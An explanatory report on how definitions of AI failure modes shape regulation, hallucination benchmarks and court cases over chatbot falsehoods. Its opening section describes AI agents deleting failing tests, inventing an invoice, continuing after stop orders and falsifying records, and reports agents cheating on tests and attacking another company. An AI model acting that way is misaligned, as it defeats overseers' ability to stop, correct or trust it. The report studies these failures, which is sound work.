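# How official definitions of AI failure modes shape liability and evaluation

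## Three kinds of AI failure and the uses of a definition

An AI failure mode is a recurring way in which an AI system goes wrong. Standards bodies, regulators, courts and the companies that build AI define these failures for different purposes. Testers need something to measure, regulators need a rule for when a company must report a problem, and courts need to decide who pays for the damage. They therefore use different vocabularies for overlapping events. Most of these events belong to one or more of three kinds.

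Fabrication is output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. For example, a chatbot might tell a traveller that the last bus leaves at a time when no bus runs. Most developers, courts and journalists call this hallucination, while the US standards body NIST calls it confabulation.

Goal-directed misbehaviour occurs when an AI system pursues an objective by means its developer or user did not want. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. Developers usually use the term misalignment, which means a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developer intends. Scheming is narrower and refers to a system covertly pursuing an unintended goal while appearing to comply.

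Loss of control means that people cannot direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an office manager tells an email assistant to stop sending payment reminders, but it keeps sending them all afternoon despite everything the manager tries.

A single event can involve all three kinds of failure. Suppose a company gives its bookkeeping to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using other software, and tells it to make the accounts balance. The agent invents an invoice to close a gap and keeps filing entries after the owner orders it to stop. The invoice is a fabrication, inventing it to hit the target is goal-directed misbehaviour, and continuing after the order to stop is a loss of control. A similar case occurred in July 2026. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents under test at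 OpenAI cheated on the test, falsified some records of their actions and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. The attack happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Five choices in every definition

Whoever writes a definition of an AI failure has to settle five things, and often settles some of them without comment.

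A definition can name a mechanism inside the system, a behaviour that people can observe, or a harm in the world. The choice determines what evidence people need to show that a failure occurred. "Misalignment" names a mechanism, so proving it means showing what the model was pursuing, and the best evidence for that (training records, internal reasoning) usually sits with the developer. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation by behaviour, as the confident presentation of false content. Anyone who has the output and knows the facts can check for that. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm, as an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of a list of results, such as a death or serious damage to property. Investigators must still trace the result back to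 the AI system, but they don't have to explain why the system failed.

Definitions also differ in whether they require intent or deception, and in whose intent matters. NIST's definition requires no intent. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, includes among its reportable events a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Under wording like that, someone has to show that an invented invoice was more than a mistake, and there is no settled way to prove deceit by a machine. Other laws focus on the intent of the people involved. Since January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has forbidden anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It adds that a disparate impact on some group does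 not by itself prove such intent, so even if a system treated one group far worse than another, a case under that section would depend on what its makers or operators meant to do.

Definitions also differ widely in how much harm they require. NIST's requires only that users may be misled. In the EU, a single death is enough for a serious incident. SB 53's central concept, "catastrophic risk", starts at a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The law also makes loss of control of a model reportable, but only where it causes death or bodily injury. That restriction was deliberate, as a California Assembly committee analysis of the bill records amendments that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in harm.

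A high threshold gives companies a line they can recognise and spares a small state office thousands of reports about trivial errors. But it also leaves near misses unreported. These are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and an authority could learn from them before anybody gets hurt.

Failure also depends on a baseline. NIST notes in a footnote that harm presumes some scenario which the harmful thing makes worse, and a system similarly fails against somebody's expectations, which may be the developer's. The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose", which the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider who describes the purpose narrowly therefore narrows what counts as poor performance. The Act partly makes up for this with a separate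 concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers what people will predictably do with a system whatever the instructions say.

The user's expectations can serve as the baseline too. NIST, for example, counts an output as confabulation if it diverges from the user's prompt. SB 53 refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", which leaves it unclear what counts as evasion when the two disagree. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain orders and the model refuses a user's order, the developer's control has worked but the user's has not. Product liability law commonly judges a product by the safety that the public may rightly expect of it.

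Finally, definitions exclude certain settings. SB 53's clause on deceptive models does not apply within an evaluation designed to elicit the deception. In Texas, the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over an AI system that nobody has deployed. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Safety testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a law that treated every instance they provoked as an incident would punish the companies that test most rigorously. But exclusions for tests rest on the assumption that a test affects nothing outside it, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that it may.

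### Where a definition takes effect

Before a product goes on sale, definitions shape the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the legal requirements. The AI Act requires this assessment for "high-risk" systems, which include certain biometric systems and AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product. The requirements include accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight. Depending on the product, either the provider checks its own system or an outside body tests and certifies it, and a CE marking then indicates that the system conforms. These requirements are not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, partly because the technical standards were late.

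An assessor can check only what the requirements and standards make measurable. If a standard measured accuracy as the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, the bookkeeping agent might score well, because the questions might not include anything like a gap in the accounts that the agent is under pressure to close. The accuracy score also wouldn't reflect the agent's failure to stop. An assessor could detect that failure only if the standard for human oversight included a test of whether the agent stops when ordered to.

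After release, definitions determine which failures a company must report. When the company discovers that something has gone wrong, it compares the event with the statutory wording and decides whether it has to tell the authorities. Under SB 53 it has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", the law's term for a reportable event, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The company is the first to classify the event, and it usually knows far more about it than anyone who might question the result. A vague term makes it easier for the company to decide that nothing reportable happened, though a precise one also shows it exactly which events it doesn't have to report.

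Liability comes later still, when someone has suffered a loss or a public authority objects to a company's conduct. Five kinds of claim matter for AI:

- **Negligence.** The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the harm.
- **Strict product liability.** Carelessness is beside the point. The claimant shows that the product had a defect, meaning that it lacked the safety people may expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage.
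- **Defamation.** This concerns a false statement about a person that reaches someone else and damages the person's reputation. In the United States the claimant generally has to prove some degree of fault as well.
- **Public nuisance.** The complaint is of an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as health or safety. Governments have brought such claims over pollution and, more recently, over opioids.
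- **Unfair business practices.** Statutes forbid unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct in trade, and public officials can often sue under them without an injured customer. Such claims often rest on a gap between what a company told the public and what it did.

None of these claims includes "hallucination" or "misalignment" as an element. A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief has to prove that the statement was false and damaging, whatever engineers call the cause. Official definitions enter court mostly as evidence. If a developer has described a failure in its own documents and estimated how often it occurs, it will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The same documents may also help the defence by showing that the developer tested for the problem and warned its users.

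### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Only some of the texts that contain these definitions are legally binding. The AI Act, SB 53 and the Texas code are law. NIST's profile, European technical standards and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models are voluntary. Companies also write their own texts, including safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. But a voluntary text can acquire legal force in several ways.

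A legislature can cite an official definition in a statute. Under the Texas code, a company that substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, or with another recognised framework, escapes liability for a violation that it discovers through its own internal review. NIST can therefore change the terms of this defence by revising its guidance, without a vote in Texas. Any gaps in the profile also carry over to the defence. The July 2024 edition lists twelve risks, including confabulation but not loss of control, and expressly sets aside speculative risks that might arise in more advanced future systems.

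California's SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. Meeting those standards counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, and failing to meet them violates California law, even if the document was originally only guidance.

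In European law, a harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies draw up at the European Commission's request. Nobody has to use it. But under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which meets it also meets the legal requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, explains that this moves the burden of proof to the public authority, which has to disprove conformity. If a definition in such a standard leaves out a kind of failure that the law arguably covers, a provider can still pass every test in the standard, and the argument shifts to whether the standard covered that requirement.

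The Commission's page describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that following the EU's code of practice also brings the presumption, but the Commission is the better authority on this point. Signing the code gives a company a useful, recognised way of showing compliance, but it does not reverse the burden of proof.

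A voluntary text can also serve as evidence of reasonable care. In a negligence case, the court can look to published standards and common industry practice to decide what a careful developer would have done. These are rarely conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless and a company may have a sound reason for doing things differently. CSET calls the safety chapter of the EU code a minimum standard of practice, and suggests that it indicates the rigour regulators might expect even from companies that comply by other means. A claimant's lawyer could make much the same argument to a judge. Texas law favours the defendant by presuming reasonable care until the state proves otherwise.

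Company documents can also create legal duties. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The law lists the topics the framework must address, including the thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer sets those thresholds. The state can therefore judge a company by a sentence its safety team wrote for internal planning, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep that sentence vague.

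The bookkeeping agent shows that definitions affect some legal outcomes but not others. If the invented invoice costs a client money, the client's negligence claim depends on the loss and on how carefully the companies behind the agent acted. The result would be the same whether the failure was called hallucination, confabulation or misalignment. California's reporting requirement, by contrast, depends on how loss of control is defined. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the event is not reportable as a loss of control, however long the agent went on ignoring its owner. The practical question for each standard, law, lawsuit and company document is therefore whether different wording would change the outcome.

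## NIST's "confabulation" and how fabrication is measured

Section 2.2 of NIST's generative AI profile uses "confabulation" to cover false content that a system presents confidently, output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context. Evaluators need the prompt and any accompanying documents to check for divergence, but they can find contradictions using only the transcript.

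Read literally, the definition covers some output that nobody would complain about. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a lease, and the summary includes the landlord's correct phone number, which isn't in the lease. The summary has diverged from its input. If the chatbot gives the wrong notice period and corrects it two lines later, it has contradicted an earlier statement. Evaluators have to decide whether to count cases like these, so two careful people could get different totals from the same transcripts.

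The word "confidently" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the tone of the text or to the probability the model assigned to its answer. NIST worries that users believe false content, often because the response sounds confident, so tone is the better reading. On that reading, a wrong answer that begins "I'm not certain, but" would arguably fall outside the false-content part of the definition, even if the user acts on it.

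Confabulation includes invented citations and invented reasoning, such as a neat series of steps given to support a wrong answer. NIST makes an allowance for images, audio and video, where people may want non-factual content.

### What NIST suggests measuring

The profile lists actions that organisations can take and tags each with the risks it addresses. Ten of the actions for measuring risk carry the confabulation tag. Several are general good practice: comparing models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) before adapting one, testing the system in realistic conditions, and not extrapolating from anecdotes. The most concrete action is checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, which an auditor could do with a sample of outputs and access to a library. A more demanding action is demonstrating construct validity, which means showing that each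 metric captures the concept it is supposed to measure.

None of the ten sets a rate, a sample size or a pass mark, and none mentions contradiction of earlier output, although the definition includes it. The actions for managing risk include keeping records of errors and near misses, and retraining or retiring models that perform outside "defined limits", but the organisation sets those limits according to its own tolerance for risk. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say they follow the profile on confabulation, even if one accepts twenty times as many false answers as the other.

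NIST does not appear to have revised or replaced the profile. In June 2026, NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 2024 edition and no successor. NIST also announced there a revision of the parent framework, which dates from January 2023. The only newer profile listed, a concept note from April 2026, concerns critical infrastructure. So the "most recent version" that Texas law refers to was still the 2024 text.

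### Other definitions of the same failure

ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 international vocabulary of trustworthiness terms that NIST's parent framework draws on, defines accuracy as the closeness of results to true values or values accepted as true. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Neither definition mentions confidence, so a system that guesses wrongly and one that admits ignorance have both failed to produce a true value. Whether a false answer makes a system unreliable depends on the system's requirements.

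Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Like earlier surveys, they separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. In their intrinsic example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK and wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. For the extrinsic kind, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

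Under a common alternative definition, a hallucination is output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions give different results when a model repeats a myth that is common in its training data, which is false but grounded, and when it makes a lucky guess at a birthday, which is true but ungrounded. NIST's wording covers the myth but probably not the guess. That suits someone harmed by a false statement, but an engineer would also want to know about the lucky guess, because the next one may be wrong.

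### The argument over the word

NIST only hints at why it chose "confabulation". In a footnote, it reports that some commenters objected to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the terms attribute human characteristics to software, which the profile treats as a risk in itself.

But confabulation is a human condition too. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023), a post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, argues for the term on clinical grounds. A hallucination is a false perception, and a chatbot that invents a book has not misperceived the prompt. The post treats confabulation as the closer parallel. It occurs in conditions that damage memory, including harmful alcohol use and neurocognitive disorders. The post adds that using "hallucination" for AI errors stigmatises people who hallucinate.

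The point about perception is mostly right, though the DEEPSEEK error may be an exception. Language models receive text in chunks called tokens, and Kalai and colleagues give D, EEP, SEE and K as an example of how that word might be split. The separate letters are not directly in the input, so the mistake looks a little like misperception. The post also acknowledges that language models work from probabilities among words and have no human-like memories. "Confabulation" is therefore also a metaphor, though a better one.

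HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, distinguishes "confabulation" from "hallucination", which NIST treats as synonyms. HITRUST's AI security requirements target confabulation, which it regards as almost always unwanted. They leave out hallucination because, it says, this is often "a feature—not a bug" of systems that involve chance. A buyer who sees "confabulation" in a security certificate and in a NIST-based policy can't assume that the term covers the same outputs in both.

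The choice of word should not change which outputs meet NIST's definition, but it may affect how people react to them. "Hallucination" suggests an illness and "fabrication" suggests a lie. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination in models differs fundamentally from the human experience, and they compare the models to students who bluff in exams.

### Malfunction or normal operation

NIST describes confabulation in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Section 2.2 calls it a "natural result" of how generative models work, because they produce text that approximates the statistical patterns of their training data, and that text may be true or false. Yet a footnote gives one possible grouping of the profile's risks and lists confabulation under malfunction. The difference could matter if a contract covers malfunctions, because a supplier might argue that a system working as designed has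 not malfunctioned.

Kalai and colleagues explain in mathematical terms why the errors are natural. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text and then adjust it in a second stage, post-training. For the base model, the paper compares two tasks: producing valid statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Producing them is in a sense harder, because it implicitly involves a judgement about every candidate. The authors imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. They turn the language model into a judge by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a threshold probability, and prove that

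error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their actual share of the training distribution. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of the test and δ is close to zero, at least about 19% of what it generates will be wrong. Standard training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

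A related result concerns facts that have no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is used to estimate how much is missing from the text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound holds even if every statement in the training text is true, and errors in the text would raise the error rate further.

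Fabrication is still avoidable in a finished product, as Kalai and colleagues state. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate, but it would be of little use to most people. Developers can reduce fabrication by making a model decline more often, and how often it declines is partly a design decision. This weakens any supplier's claim that nothing could be done, though it does not show that a particular fabrication rate was unreasonable.

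### Why common scoring rewards guessing

Developers can teach a model to decline to answer during post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so guessing always raises its expected score. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The exception, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting ignorance, but may still rate it below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

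OpenAI's plain-language explainer *Why language models hallucinate* cites results from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and o4-mini declined 1%, but ranking models by accuracy gives no credit for declining.

As a remedy, the paper proposes stating a confidence target in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure loses a full point on average and should decline. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The paper recommends adding such targets to mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, which grades software fixes. It argues that a few specialist hallucination tests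 cannot outweigh dozens of prominent ones that reward guessing.

The incentive is real, but the argument understates developers' responsibility. OpenAI says errors are worse than abstentions, and it could train its models accordingly and accept a lower place in some rankings. The scheme is also crude, as the paper acknowledges. It treats all errors as equally serious, so a wrong birthday would lose as many points as a wrong drug dose, and a biography with one false sentence would be penalized as much as one with ten. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

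At least one ranking now gives some weight to not guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published the weights of its overall index in June 2026 and has since replaced that version. Not hallucinating counted for 4% of the total. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues found to give no credit for "I don't know", together counted for 18%.

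### From a definition to a percentage

The 4% came from a test called AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis (2025) launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it as a measure of both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when its knowledge runs out. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. On the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm defines its hallucination rate as

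wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so correct answers are not part of the calculation.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% at maximum effort in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In late October, the firm's article on the launch of Gemini 4 Carbon put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, also at maximum effort. The lowest rates on the results page are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort.

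Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test. Astra's hallucination rate does not mean that it gets more than half of its facts wrong. An example with two imaginary models and 100 questions shows how a model can do well on accuracy and badly on the hallucination rate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong | 9 | 10 |
| Declined | 1 | 40 |
| Errors per question asked | 9% | 10% |
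| Errors per answer given | 9.1% (9 of 99) | 16.7% (10 of 60) |
| Artificial Analysis rate | 90% (9 of 10) | 20% (10 of 50) |

Model A gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than model B, so it does better on any score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, however harsh the penalty. Yet its hallucination rate is four and a half times as high as model B's. If model A correctly answered the one question it declined, its rate would rise to 100% with no new errors.

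The rate is still useful because it describes how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Suppose both models are tested on a specialist subject where A can answer 30% of the questions and B can answer 10%, and each guesses at the rest as often as before. A would then give 63 wrong answers per 100 questions and B would give 18. A is the better choice for questions like those in the original test, but B may be safer for someone who asks mostly obscure questions and can't check the answers.

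The firm's figures allow a rough version of this calculation for real models. Its net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. This penalty matches a confidence target of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 at maximum effort and rate of 50% imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply about 59 right and 5 wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 46, so with a rate of 4% it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Its rate is low because it declines nearly all of the others or answers them only in part.

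AA-Omniscience covers only the false-content part of NIST's definition. Divergence from the input needs a different kind of test, such as Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey. An AI agent does legal work, and graders check the result against the source documents. A single material hallucination, such as an invented clause, means the work gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Immaterial errors may not affect the score, so someone has to decide which errors are material.

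### What a published rate can and cannot show

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had two very different published rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's own test gave 4.2%, down from 12.2%. Both tests show a large improvement, but nobody could predict one test's figures from the other's. Outsiders can't fully explain the gap either. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the technical document published with the model gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's test. The document didn't even state how many questions the test had.

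OpenAI's figure also changed. Forlini reports that the launch announcement gave 4.2% in its first archived version on September 3, 2% in one archived three hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Without the number of questions, nobody can judge how much of the change was noise. If the test had 200 questions, a result of 4.2% would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 8%. With 10,000 questions, the range would be about 3.8% to 4.6%, and a drop to 2% would need another explanation.

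A buyer can use published rates to compare models on the same version of the same test if the effort settings are also comparable. GPT-6 Astra's 51% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% can't be compared this way, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions between the two measurements. Even with a fair comparison, the buyer can't predict how many false statements a model will make at work. Short factual questions are a poor guide to how well a model summarises contracts, and a product that searches the web may behave differently from the model alone. Counts of right, wrong and declined answers are more useful than a single percentage, and a trial on the buyer's own documents is more useful still.

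An auditor can rerun a test if the company discloses enough about it, and can check whether the metric fits the definition the company says it follows. A company that adopts NIST's definition but reports only a test of factual recall has not measured divergence or contradiction, which the definition also covers. An auditor will find it harder to judge whether the reported rate is good enough, because NIST sets no pass mark and a legal requirement of accuracy may use a different measure.

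A published rate may help show a court that the developer could foresee fabrication, but it is weak evidence about any particular statement. A 4% rate on the Artificial Analysis measure doesn't make a given sentence 96% likely to be true. A claimant might point to Gemini 4 Argon's 4% and argue that a developer whose model had a 59% rate was careless. The developer could answer that its model answers far more questions correctly, and the court would then need to see how each model performs on questions like the one that caused the harm.

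## Court cases over false statements by chatbots

In the main rulings so far on false statements by chatbots, judges asked much the same questions as they would about a newspaper article or a clerk's advice: whether the statement reached anyone, whether the company was at fault, whether someone could reasonably rely on the statement, and what damage it did. The rulings did not depend on hallucination rates.

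A developer's warning that its model fabricates information can help either side. A defendant can argue that nobody who has seen the warning would take the output as fact, and a claimant can argue that the company foresaw the harm and was negligent not to prevent it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT's summary named Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, as the defendant, accused of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, as ABA Journal reported. The complaint had nothing to do with Walters, and he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

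On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, ending the case without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under the court's test, quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a "reasonable reader" in Riehl's position could not have taken it as stating facts about Walters. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI's terms of service, which told users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". Besides this general warning, Riehl had the complaint itself, he had to ask repeatedly before the false summary appeared, and the lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's training data.

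This makes the first ground narrower than it may seem. Suppose an employer types a job applicant's name into a chatbot and reads that the applicant embezzled money. The employer sees the same general warning as Riehl but has no court document to compare with the answer. The Georgia ruling doesn't settle whether the warning alone would be enough. Even Gibson Dunn, the firm that defended OpenAI, attributes the result to both the warnings and the red flags in that conversation.

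The second ground was fault. Walters had to prove at least negligence and, as a public figure, "actual malice", which in US law means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. General knowledge that the model sometimes fabricates was not enough to show that OpenAI knew it would invent a lawsuit against Walters.

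On negligence, Walters offered little to counter OpenAI's expert witness, who described the company's precautions. Walters therefore had no standard of care by which to show that OpenAI had fallen short. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the order as rejecting the idea that a developer is automatically liable whenever its model hallucinates. Goldman also thinks the court implied that taking steps against hallucination always rules out actual malice. If so, the court went too far, because a company could spend heavily on reducing errors in general and still ignore a letter about one specific false statement.

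The last ground was the lack of damage. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters admitted under questioning that the output had not harmed him. Riehl never published it, and Walters had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

It helped OpenAI that fabrication was a familiar, named problem, and that there were warnings to users and evidence of work to reduce it. But Walters was also an unusually weak claimant, and a Georgia trial court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

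### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt lost a grandmother in November 2022 and used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied within days, and spent months trying to get a partial refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

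In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated a false statement by the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in giving it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare for the two flights. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

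Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or how they would know which part to believe.

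Nobody established whether the chatbot had fabricated anything. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the exchange took place a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the answer may have come from an outdated script. The answer would probably count as false content under NIST's definition either way, but the tribunal did not need to classify the error.

The tribunal also found negligence much more readily than the Georgia court. It concluded that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, without naming any check that the airline had left out or asking what other airlines did. Air Canada had submitted no evidence of its precautions. A company that could show it had tested and corrected its chatbot might do better, although the tribunal's reasoning would make it hard to blame the customer.

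Moffatt is a modest precedent. Small-claims decisions of this kind do not bind other courts, and nothing suggests that the customer saw a warning about accuracy. The case also concerns a customer who relied on a company's statement about its own prices, whereas a person defamed by a chatbot usually took no part in the conversation and did not rely on anything the chatbot said.

### Notice and loss in the later US cases

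The American claimants who followed Walters have tried to show two things missing from that case, either that the company had been warned before the false statements appeared or that the claimant had suffered a measurable loss.

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta and Google. He alleged that Meta's AI had falsely placed him at the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement did not decide any legal question, and the same article, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, noted that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by an AI chatbot.

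The court has issued a ruling in Starbuck's $15 million case against Google. Starbuck lists 22 statements made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented accusations of rape, an invented criminal record and a shooting that never happened. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and could not name anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*).

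On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the claimant could conceivably win. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The decision therefore does not establish that Google defamed anyone, or even that a chatbot's maker can be liable for defamatory output.

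*Walters* did not settle the Delaware case against Google, because the Georgia judge had evidence about which warnings Riehl saw and how the conversation went. The Delaware judge had no such evidence and declined to assume what warnings Google's users saw, where they appeared or how they were worded. A company that relies on a disclaimer may therefore have to go through discovery, the costly stage at which the parties exchange evidence, before the disclaimer can help it. Delaware law also does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement.

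Another difference is that Starbuck says he gave Google notice. He says that he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. The judge accepted that such notice could help prove actual malice if the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible people at Google could have acted but did not. The court did not have the contents of the letters, so their value as evidence is still unknown. Starbuck must eventually show what particular people at Google knew, because US law does not attribute actual malice to a company as a whole.

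Starbuck also relies on the AI's statements about itself. He alleges that Google's AI "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a deliberate bias against people whom Google's executives dislike. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he accused of constant falsehood. The judge replied that the system might have been right on these points, and that was enough at this stage. But a chatbot can fabricate claims about its own usage records or design, as it can about anything else, so Google's actual records should be far better evidence.

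The judge also noted that Starbuck accuses the AI of inventing sources, and that courts have treated invented sources as evidence of actual malice. This makes sense for a human reporter, who knows that a source they made up doesn't exist. When a language model produces a fake citation, perhaps nobody at the company knows it is fake. Calling the output a "fabrication" may help a claimant by inviting comparison with a dishonest reporter, but the legal test is still what the responsible people knew.

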